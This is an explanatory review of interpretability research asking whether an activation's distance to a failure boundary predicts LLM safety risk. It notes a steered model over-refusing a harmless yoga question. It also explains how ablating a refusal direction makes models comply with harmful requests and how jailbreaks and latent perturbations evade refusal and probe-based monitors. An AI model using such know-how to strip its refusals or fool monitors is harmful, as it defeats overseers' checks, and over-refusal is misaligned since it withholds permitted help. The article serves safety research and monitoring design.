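# Does Distance to Failure in Representation Space Mean Anything for Model Safety?

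## Activations, directions, probes and safety failures

Large language models are neural networks that generate text one small piece at a time. Developers train the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, and safety researchers mostly test that training by sending harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. Other researchers study what happens inside the model. As it processes a prompt, the network computes long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points that precede harmful answers cluster in one region of that space, another point's distance from that region might show how close the model came to giving a harmful answer, even on a prompt it refused. Several monitors and audits depend on some version of this idea.

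### From tokens to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Almost all large language models are transformers, networks that pass these tokens through a stack of layers. The model starts from a stored vector for each token, the embedding, and each layer adds to that vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, then works on each token's vector separately. If x is one token's vector as it enters a layer, the layer computes (leaving aside details such as normalisation)

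a = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

new x = a + MLP(a)

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream because each layer only adds to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, a channel between layers that does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. They also point out that the stream has no privileged axes. Rotating the whole space, and the model's weight matrices with it, would not change the model's behaviour, so a single number in the vector need not mean anything by itself. Rotation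 preserves distances and angles, so they are more natural to study than single coordinates.

An activation, or hidden state, is the vector for one token at one layer, and a layer's representation space is the set of possible activations at that layer. A prompt therefore produces one point per token at each layer. The 8-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token prompt produces 640 points, and each token of the answer adds 32 more. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists vectors of 2,880 numbers, so their coordinates can't be matched directly to those of the Llama model.

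Anyone who refers to "the" activation of a prompt has therefore already chosen where to measure it. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, use the final token of the prompt at every layer. This common choice is sensible because attention only reaches backwards, so a token in the middle of the prompt has no access to the words after it. Models that write out their reasoning before answering provide more tokens to choose from. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) averages activations over either the last few tokens of the prompt or the entire reasoning trace, and the two averages may give different results.

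### Concepts as directions

The usual way to find meaning in these spaces is to look for directions. In early word vectors, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step changed the gender of a word. Under the linear representation hypothesis, whole networks likewise represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Each activation has a position along thousands of these directions at once, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that inputs with similar features land near one another. By the same logic, two prompts can land far apart for reasons unrelated to safety, such as being in different languages, and measuring along one direction is a way to ignore those other differences.

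The linear representation hypothesis is less settled than its popularity suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. One counterexample to the strong version is that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is hard to refute, so it gives little reason to expect any particular feature to be a direction. Finding a direction for one combination of concept, model, layer and dataset does not show that one exists for another.

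A probe's accuracy can also depend heavily on the choice of concept. In a small network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes identified whether a piece was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but identified whether it belonged to the player to move or the opponent with 99% accuracy. Someone who had tested only for colour would have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly. Like black and white, "harmful" is a human category, and the model's own categories may divide requests somewhat differently.

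### Finding a direction and measuring along it

The simplest recipe for a direction is the difference in means. Researchers collect activations for two kinds of input, say harmful and harmless requests, average each group and subtract:

r = (mean of harmful activations) − (mean of harmless activations)

Suppose a toy model's activations each consist of three numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 2, 1) and (2, 4, 1), and two harmless prompts give (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). The harmful mean is (3, 3, 1) and the harmless mean is (1, 1, 0), so their difference is r = (2, 2, 1). The length of r is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. Dividing r by its length gives u = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which has the same direction as r but length 1.

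The projection of an activation h measures how far it extends along that direction:

projection = h · u

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up. A new prompt with h = (3, 0, 3) has projection 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The harmful mean projects to 4.33 and the harmless mean to 1.33, and the halfway mark is 2.83. The new prompt therefore falls on the harmful side, but only by 0.17.

A probe is a small classifier that learns its own direction from labelled examples. In its common linear form it computes

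score = w · h + b

and converts the score s into a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the scores fit the labels. The decision boundary is the set of points with score zero, and the score divided by the length of w is the margin, the signed distance from that boundary.

In the toy model, a probe with w = (1, 1, 0) and b = −4 gives both harmful prompts a score of 2 and both harmless prompts a score of −2, so it makes no mistakes on the training examples. The new prompt scores −1, which corresponds to a 27% probability of being harmful and a margin of −0.71. The two methods agree on every training example but classify the new prompt differently, because the four examples don't determine what a large third number means. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so methods that agree on a few hundred training prompts can easily disagree on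 new ones.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trains a probe at every layer and treats success as evidence that the information is linearly decodable there, meaning that a flat boundary can separate the classes. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the activation is a fixed function of the text the model received, so it can make information in the text easier to extract but cannot hold information about the outcome that the text lacks.

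### Steering and removal

Probes leave open whether the model's behaviour depends on the direction they find. To test that, researchers change the activation while the model runs and watch the output. Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a number α:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 1 and v = r, the harmless toy activation (2, 0, 0) becomes (4, 2, 1), which is also the activation of one of the harmful prompts. In a real model, the shifted point may not match the activation of any actual prompt. The vector may come from a single pair of contrasting prompts or from the average difference over many pairs, which is the method *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) follows.

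Removing a direction, also called ablation, subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

For h = (3, 0, 3), the projection is 3 and 3u is (2, 2, 1), so removing the direction leaves (1, −2, 2), whose projection is zero. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, while removal moves each one by the amount needed to bring its projection to zero. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used both operations to identify a refusal direction, whose removal suppresses refusal and whose addition induces it. They added the vector at one layer but removed the direction at every layer and token, so that later layers could not reintroduce it.

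The size of a step means little without knowing the model and the activation it starts from. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest α that made models refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts without refusing too many harmless ones. With vectors of length 1, they chose 100 for a Gemma model and 2.5 for a Llama model. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that even within one model, the effect of a fixed vector depends on the activation it is added to and on how the remaining layers process the result.

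### Scoring a detector

Using a projection or a probe as an alarm requires a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The most common summary, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. But a threshold that allows no false alarms catches only one of the two harmful prompts.

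That second kind of figure, the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, is closer to what an operator needs, since false alarms waste time and annoy users. It can be much lower than AUROC. One of Gao's monitors, which combined activations with features of the visible text to flag high-stakes inputs, reached an AUROC of 0.957. With its threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught 64% of the high-stakes inputs. If each reading has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten independent readings of the same harmless task have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

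AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the scores without changing their order leaves it the same. A high AUROC can mean that a detector ranks prompts very well, but it doesn't show that twice the distance means half the risk, or that a given distance has any fixed meaning.

### What counts as a failure

Most of this research studies harmful compliance, a failure in which the model gives the help that a harmful request asks for instead of refusing. Joad and colleagues sort outcomes into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused. Refusing a harmless request, known as over-refusal, is a failure of usefulness rather than safety. It matters here because a method that makes a model refuse everything would look perfectly safe if researchers counted only harmful answers.

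A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same requests in plain form and as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses was 11.08% for the plain requests and 18.65% for the jailbreaks. They stress that two systems with similar scores on plain requests can differ substantially in how easily they are jailbroken.

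Somebody, or something, has to decide which responses count. Early studies searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and treated any response without one as a success for the attacker. As Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, explains, a response can avoid those phrases and still contain nothing useful. Most studies now hand the request and the response to a judge, usually another language model. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a collection of 510 harmful behaviours, trained a classifier for the purpose and defined the attack success rate as

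attack success rate = (number of responses judged harmful) / (number of test prompts)

The failure rate describes the set of prompts as a whole. In HarmBench, the model always chooses its most probable next token, so each prompt produces one response and one verdict, which does not show how likely the model was to fail on that prompt.

Judges also disagree, sometimes widely. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same 900 responses and the same instructions, and the share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The smaller judges tended to label harmful answers "evasive" when they were framed as fiction or history. Without the three judges that did this most, the highest rate was only about twice the lowest. This uncertainty carries over to any claim about nearness to failure, because the judge's labels help determine where failure begins.

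Suppose a model refuses a harmful request, and every judge agrees that it refused. The behavioural record contains one safe response, but we can't tell from it how close the model was to complying. The refusal might have held under any rewording of the request or any modest disturbance of the activations. Or the model might have been "one small step from complying and simply never pushed", as Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) put it in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*.

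## What "distance to failure" measures, and why it might predict risk

Researchers use "distance to failure" or a similar name for at least five quantities: the distance from an activation to the average unsafe example, the distance to the nearest unsafe examples, the margin from a probe's boundary, the distance from the model's normal activations, and the length of the smallest change to an activation that flips the model's behaviour. Only the last is defined by the model's behaviour. The other four describe where an activation lies relative to a collection of examples, and experiments are needed to determine whether that position affects what the model does next.

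### Distances to labelled examples

Sim and Park compute three of these quantities side by side at every layer. They start with the mean activation of the unsafe prompts, μ_unsafe, and of the safe prompts, μ_safe. For a new activation h,

centroid margin = ‖h − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖h − μ_safe‖

where ‖ ‖ means ordinary straight-line length. A positive margin means that h lies closer to the safe mean. The toy prompt (3, 0, 3) from earlier is 3.6 from the harmful mean and 3.7 from the harmless one, so its centroid margin is about −0.1, just on the unsafe side. The margin is zero exactly where the projection onto the difference-in-means direction passes the halfway mark.

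Their neighbour margin ignores the means and looks at the eight closest examples of each kind:

neighbour margin = (average distance to the 8 nearest unsafe examples) − (average distance to the 8 nearest safe examples)

Distance here is cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two activations, so their lengths don't affect it. This measure can capture a region that curves or splits into several clumps, which a single mean can't represent.

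The third measure comes from a linear probe. Sim and Park first standardise the activation, subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its spread (its standard deviation), and then compute

linear margin = w · z + b

where z is the standardised activation. They don't divide by the length of w, so the result is a classifier's score and not a length. Doubling w and b would double every linear margin without moving the boundary.

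The meaning of all three measures depends on the labels. Sim and Park's benchmarks label the prompt, not the model's answer. "Unsafe" therefore means that the prompt resembles harmful prompts, most of which a well-trained model refuses. A prompt far inside the unsafe region may be one that the model refuses very reliably.

*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reverses the direction of danger by drawing the region around different examples. It studied the chat model Vicuna-7B and drew a "safety boundary" around the harmful prompts that the model refused. Successful jailbreaks mostly lay outside that boundary. On this account, an activation becomes dangerous by leaving the cluster of recognisably harmful prompts, though the same move could register as progress toward safety on the centroid margin. The two approaches are compatible because the centroid margin measures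 how strongly the model represents a request as harmful, while the safety boundary is used to measure how far the request has escaped the model's check for harm.

Distance to a mean is also hard to interpret in high dimensions because hardly any examples lie near their own mean. If 1,024 independent coordinates each have a spread of 1, a typical point lies √1,024 = 32 from the mean, and that distance varies by only about 0.7 from point to point. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, found this pattern in 10,000 harmless texts that a separate embedding model had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers: 90% of the texts lay in a thin shell around the mean. A distance of 30 from the unsafe mean could therefore be ordinary for an unsafe example, so the distance is informative only when compared with those of the unsafe examples themselves. *TrajGuard* (2026), a method for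 detecting jailbreaks while the model writes, makes that comparison by setting the radius of its malicious region so that 90% of its malicious reference examples fall inside.

### Distance from normal activations

Labelled failures are scarce, and new attacks may not resemble old ones. Some detectors therefore learn only what normal activations look like and treat distance from them as a warning. The usual formula is the Mahalanobis distance,

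d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where μ is the mean of the normal activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If the coordinates vary independently, the formula amounts to dividing each one by its spread before measuring length. A step of 5 counts for little along a coordinate that routinely varies by 10, and for a lot along one that varies by 1. *TrajGuard* computes this distance twice, once to a benign region and once to a malicious one, so rescaling is also available to methods that do have unsafe examples.

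Rescaling can change the results considerably. When Ganguly and colleagues used distance from the safe mean to separate toxic texts from safe ones, plain distance gave an AUROC of 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.944. Those vectors came from the embedding model, not from inside a chat model, but language models' activations have similarly uneven spreads. According to *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), a few high-variance coordinates can dominate the cosine similarity between two activations. The same concern applies to the neighbour margin above, which Sim and Park define on raw activations.

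*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) tested distance from normal in six chat models, using the activation at the end of each response. On the five larger models, Mahalanobis distance separated unsafe cases from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.91. A probe trained on unsafe examples reached 0.97 to 0.99. At a 5% false-alarm rate, Mahalanobis distance detected 41–64% of unsafe cases, and the probe detected at least 90%.

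A larger problem is that unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. Another of their detectors recodes each activation as a short list of active features, then measures its distance to the nearest cluster of safe examples. Its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 across the six models, but fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 when the researchers added two kinds of harmless text that were new to the detector. An AUROC below 0.5 means that harmless inputs usually received higher risk scores than unsafe ones. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data raised every AUROC above 0.96, but this requires some labelled unsafe examples after all. On its own, distance from normal measures how unusual an input is, and that is evidence of danger only where unusual inputs tend to be dangerous.

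### The smallest change that flips the behaviour

The remaining definition starts from the output. Take the activation h at some layer, add a change δ, and let the rest of the model run. The flip distance is

d(h) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the model, continuing from h + δ, fails

When a model refuses a harmful request, failure would mean complying with it. This definition uses no unsafe examples, but a judge still has to decide what counts as compliance, and someone has to choose which layer and tokens to change.

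The idea comes from research on image classifiers. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) defined a margin between the activation at any layer and the network's final decision boundary. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, define the distance as the smallest displacement that makes the scores of two classes tie. Nobody can compute that exactly for a deep network, because the boundary curves, so they use an approximation:

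d ≈ (f₁ − f₂) / ‖∇f₁ − ∇f₂‖

Here f₁ and f₂ are the scores of the leading class and its rival, and ∇ denotes how quickly each score changes as the activation moves. If the leading class is ahead by 6 points and moving in the best direction closes the gap by 2 points per unit of distance, the estimated distance is 3 units. The estimate is exact if the scores change at a constant rate, but may be badly wrong otherwise.

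Flip distance is harder to measure in a language model, because compliance depends on the whole answer rather than on which of two scores is higher. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues instead limit the size of δ and search within that limit for a change that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". They then generate the answer and have it judged. If the search succeeds, the flip distance is no larger than the change it found. We learn much less from an unsuccessful search, since a better one might have succeeded. Their Latent Vulnerability Score divides the loss of harmlessness in the output by a logarithm of the size of the change, so it measures how much damage a change does relative to its size, rather than the smallest change that does damage.

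Random changes to activations can be used to measure a different distance. Gao, Geng and colleagues shifted activations in random directions by increasing amounts and recorded the size of shift at which the model's refusals declined fastest, which they call the Most Vulnerable Distance. It describes a set of prompts as a whole and can be much larger than the flip distance of a typical prompt in the set. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves only about 1/64 along any particular direction, so reaching a boundary one unit away could require a random step of around 64.

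A model's flip distance is different from that of a detector attached to it. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email for a model to read. The paper defines a "Latent Robustness Radius" as the smallest change that carries a harmless input across the detector's boundary. With a flat boundary and a direction of length 1, the radius is the threshold minus the projection. The paper proves that no smaller change can trigger a false alarm, but this doesn't establish how large a change would make the model follow an injected instruction.

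Even a true flip distance has no natural unit. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues point out that in a common type of network, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's weights by it changes distances at the first of these layers but leaves every classification the same. Many transformers allow something similar, because each layer normalises the residual stream before using it. Doubling the embeddings and everything the layers add to the stream would double the distances and leave the output essentially unchanged. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) explains that comparing margins between models or layers requires some normalisation, because activations might range from 0 to 1 in one model and from 0 to 100 in another. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues divide by the overall spread of the layer's activations.

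### A worked example

The measures can disagree even in a space with two coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate has a spread of 10, the second has a spread of 1, and the two vary independently. The mean of the unsafe examples is (0, 0), activation A is at (8, 0), and activation B is at (0, 3).

In plain distance, B is 3 from the unsafe mean and A is 8, so B is nearer. Dividing each coordinate by its spread turns A into (0.8, 0) and leaves B at (0, 3), which makes A nearer. Dividing both coordinates by one overall number, as in the normalisation just described, would scale both distances by the same factor, so B would still be nearer.

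Suppose that the later layers use only the second coordinate, and that the model fails whenever that coordinate is below 1. Then A has already failed, while B would have to move 2 units to fail. The rescaled distance put the two in the right order, but only by luck, because if the model instead failed whenever the first coordinate was below 1, B would already have failed and A would be 7 units from failure.

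| Measure | A = (8, 0) | B = (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance to the unsafe mean | 8 | 3 |
| Distance after dividing by the spreads | 0.8 | 3 |
| Distance to failure if the model fails when the second coordinate is below 1 | already failed | 2 |
| Distance to failure if the model fails when the first coordinate is below 1 | 7 | already failed |

The positions and the spreads are the same in every row. The answer depends on how the rest of the model uses the coordinates, which cannot be calculated from the positions alone.

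### Why position might predict risk

A distance might show how close a refusal came to being a failure, which a single response can't. That matters because testing can miss rare failures that appear in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, there is about a 99% chance that 100 attempts will produce none.

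Such failures are common in models that look safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% on the single-answer test but reached 63.9% with repeated sampling.

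Repeated sampling is an alternative to geometry for measuring risk. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled output shows the behaviour in question. This gives a graded measure of risk on a single prompt, has a clear meaning and doesn't require activations. But it takes a lot of computation, since sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means generating more than three million answers per model. Obtaining an activation takes only one pass through the prompt, so if a distance tracked the probability of failure, it could indicate risk with far less computation. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, rank whole models from their activations without generating any answers, and report that this takes under 1% of the tokens that conventional testing with attack prompts would use.

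The argument that a distance learned from examples does track it has four premises:

1. Failing and safe cases occupy separable regions of representation space.
2. A boundary found from examples is right for new inputs.
3. Moving an activation toward that boundary brings the model's behaviour closer to failing.
4. Nearness to the boundary raises the probability of failure in use.

Distance from normal replaces premise 1 with the assumption that failures fall outside the normal region. The flip distance doesn't depend on a boundary fitted to examples, but it still measures risk only if premise 4 holds.

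The method in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) assumes premise 1. It represents the safe set as a polytope, a region with flat faces, and learns the faces from examples labelled safe or unsafe. Each face is a linear constraint that a safe activation must satisfy. The premise would be false if failures lay scattered among safe cases at every layer, so that no classifier could tell them apart on prompts it hadn't trained on. Testing this requires held-out prompts because, in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 4,097 points, however they are labelled. Even a perfect split between harmful and harmless prompts wouldn't show that the harmful prompts a model answers lie apart from those it refuses.

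Gao, Geng and colleagues found some evidence against neat regions when they reran earlier analyses with more data. Activations for harmful and harmless prompts looked linearly separable with 100 prompts of each type, but overlapped in most layers with more than 30,000 prompts in all. However, the analysis used two-dimensional projections, and activations that overlap in a projection may still be separate in the full space.

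Premise 2 can fail even if premise 1 holds, because the regions may exist but the available examples may not show where they are. A boundary that worked on familiar prompts but put failures from a new source on the safe side would be evidence against it. Researchers check for this by holding out whole benchmarks or attack methods. Measuring distance requires a more accurate boundary than classifying does. If the fitted boundary is 2 units out of place, a prompt 10 units away still gets the right label, but one that appears to be 1 unit from failing may have failed already. Such errors matter most for the prompts nearest the boundary, which are the ones a safety measurement is for.

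The third premise is causal, so testing it requires steering. A probe may rely on information that the later layers don't use, as it would in the example if it relied on the first coordinate while the model used only the second. If steering toward the boundary doesn't make compliance more likely, or if random pushes of the same size work just as well, the premise is wrong for that boundary. The premise can also fail in comparisons between models. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues built models that got almost the same scores as the originals from a fixed probe, but small pushes made them comply far more often.

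Premise 4 concerns ordinary use, where nobody adds vectors to activations, but users change words, conversations grow longer, and the software samples different tokens. The premise would be false if, among prompts that a model currently refuses, those near the boundary turned into failures under such changes no more often than those far from it. That could happen even with a perfectly measured flip distance, because changes to real text may never move the activation along the shortest path to failure. In the first version of the example, B is 2 units from failing along the second coordinate, but it will never fail if rewording the prompt moves its activation only along the first.

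## Whether refusal occupies a direction, a cone or something less fixed

Refusal is at least as fair a test of premise 1 as any other behaviour, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise and researchers have repeatedly found directions that turn refusal on and off. The failure in this case is harmful compliance.

### A direction that switches refusal on and off

The idea of a single refusal direction comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, where the model has processed the whole request but has not started to answer. For each of these tokens at each layer, the difference between the mean harmful and mean harmless activations gave one candidate direction. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such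 tokens, so it had 160 candidates.

They tested the candidates on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions. To save time, they estimated the chance of refusal from the first token of the answer, since a model that begins with "I" is usually about to write "I cannot". They chose the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful instructions, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless ones and that removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless ones. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might simply block the opening words of a refusal. The chosen layer was about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B and over three-quarters of the way through Qwen 72B.

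They then ran two causal tests on new instructions, 100 harmful and 100 harmless. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions. Removing the direction made these refusals much rarer and produced harmful answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. With the direction added, a Gemma model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

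A further test used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. With the direction removed, three Qwen models answered 78–84% of them harmfully, up from 7–10%. The result for Llama-2 depended heavily on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The three Llama-2 models answered 4–23% harmfully with their default system prompt, which asks for safe answers, and 61–80% without it. The prompt's wording alone doesn't explain the gap, because two Qwen models given the same prompt still answered more than 75% harmfully.

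The Llama-2 result is a problem for using this direction to measure risk. Removing the direction sets every activation's projection onto it to zero, with or without the system prompt, so something other than the projection must have determined whether the model complied.

Removing the direction had a fairly specific effect. Most models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, although all 13 did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. There is also some evidence, from one string in one model, that text alone can move activations along the direction. In Qwen 1.8B, an optimised string of characters that jailbreaks the model reduced the alignment of harmful prompts with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts, and random strings of the same length did not.

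Arditi and colleagues call their result "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to find the direction. They also leave open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something else, such as harm or danger.

### Many directions, one effect

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the refusal direction is unique. Instead of averaging activations, they used optimisation, adjusting a random vector until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones without changing its answers to harmless ones. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, and lowered TruthfulQA scores less.

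They then looked for whole sets of such directions. A cone with basis vectors b₁ to b_N contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero

where the basis vectors are at right angles to one another. They optimised the basis so that every direction in the cone would control refusal, and checked this by sampling 256 directions from each cone. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions. However, the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as its dimension grew, especially in smaller models. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, performance fell off significantly beyond four dimensions.

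The cone contains directions for changing activations, so the activations of refused prompts need not form a cone. A toy model shows the difference. Suppose activations have two coordinates, x and y, and the model refuses whenever x + y is more than 4. It refuses a harmful prompt at (3, 3) and answers a harmless one at (0, 0).

Removing the x direction from the harmful prompt leaves (0, 3), and the model complies. Adding 5 units of x to the harmless prompt gives (5, 0), and the model refuses. The y direction and every direction between x and y have the same effects, so the model has a two-dimensional cone of controlling directions. A direction outside the cone, such as (0.6, −0.8), has neither effect. The boundary between refusal and compliance is still a single straight line, so finding a cone doesn't show that the boundary is complicated.

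Refusal directions at right angles to each other don't necessarily work through separate mechanisms. Removing one doesn't immediately change the projection onto the other, but later layers can still link them. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, giving (3, 4). If the first coordinate is removed beforehand, the next layer gives (0, 1), so the second coordinate is 1 instead of 4. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of effect on 128 harmful instructions. When they removed the difference-in-means direction, the activations in later layers became less aligned with a refusal direction at right angles to it. Removing that refusal direction also made later activations less aligned with the difference-in-means direction.

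They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer l under study,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with μ removed, λ)

and the same equation holds with λ and μ exchanged. Here x⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation at layer l, and the removal of μ applies at all earlier layers as well, so the condition captures effects that build up through the network. In practice they penalised any difference between the two sides during the search, measuring it at the final token of harmful instructions.

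Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still controlled refusal, though each new one was weaker than the last. Removing several together worked better than removing one. In the small Gemma model, removing four or more was more effective than removing the difference-in-means direction, while combining difference-in-means directions from different layers didn't help. This is good evidence that the network can produce refusal in more than one way. We can't tell from it how many ways there are, because the search used the same target answers for every direction, and the researchers say there may be other regions that mediate refusal that they haven't found.

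### One dimension is enough for some refusals

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* how many directions an intervention needs at once. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably induces and suppresses it. Adding dimensions should help up to that number and make little difference beyond it. A response counts as a success only if the behaviour changes as intended and the text stays coherent.

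Wang and colleagues used three methods to build sets of one, two, three and five directions, and tested them on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. One dimension was enough for refusals triggered by safety training. All three methods found an effective direction in the Qwen model, and two of them did so in the Llama model. This is consistent with the cones because Wollschläger and colleagues were mapping the range of directions that work on their own, while Wang and colleagues were counting how many an intervention has to use together. The toy model, for example, has both a two-dimensional cone and a steering dimensionality of one.

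Refusal in general was much harder to control. Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse every request, even a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Removing the safety-derived directions did little to suppress these refusals. Removing directions derived from general refusals, even five at a time, was ineffective in the Llama model and made the Qwen model's text incoherent.

Part of that difference may come from the measurement. The safety directions come from comparing harmful with harmless prompts, while the general ones come from comparing finished refusals with finished answers to the same harmless question, so the two sets of activations are taken from different points in the text as well as different kinds of refusal.

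Joad and colleagues found a similar limit with a different design. They derived a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests with missing information and requests that assume the model has a body. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, and some pairs were close to 0.

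Adding any of the 11 directions to the Gemma model made it refuse at least 92% of the harmful test prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones, so none of them improved its ability to tell the two apart. The style of refusal varied with the direction. The direction from requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it was not human, while the one from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

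Removing directions had more selective effects. In the Gemma model, removing a direction estimated from one kind of refusal reversed at most about 14% of the refusals in a mixed pool, but removing a direction estimated from all 11 kinds together reversed 81%. In the other two models, removing the mixed direction reversed 70% and 87%. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features shared by all the refusals, plus others specific to a topic or style. The choice of examples therefore matters a good deal when measuring distance, because a projection onto a direction from one kind of refusal can miss much of what produces another kind.

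### The direction depends on the layer output and the training

Researchers can estimate the refusal direction at different places in a model, even with the same examples. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) compared the residual stream with a single layer's output before it joins the stream. Their main model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a continually updated state instead of using attention. They added a refusal direction on jailbroken prompts to see whether the model would refuse again.

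The jailbreak, which pushes the model to start its answer with an agreeable phrase, originally succeeded 98% of the time. Adding a direction estimated from the layer output cut that to 6%, whether it was added to the layer output or to the residual stream. With a direction estimated in the stream and added at the same size, the measured success rate was 100%. But this addition garbled the text, and the judge tends to count garbled text as compliance, so the 100% rate doesn't mean the answers were useful to an attacker. In Mistral-7B, a transformer, the corresponding rates were 15%, 23% and 48%, and the difference between the first two was within the margin of error.

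Bosco and Srinivasan also found a narrow range of smaller pushes for which the residual stream direction worked. Their result therefore conflicts less than it first appears to with that of Arditi and colleagues, who estimated their directions in the stream. The safer conclusion is that two reasonable estimates of "the refusal direction" from one model can behave very differently. A single direction also wasn't always enough. Against jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character, it only reduced the success rate from 81.5% to 30%. A second direction fixed this, but the fix didn't carry over to other attacks.

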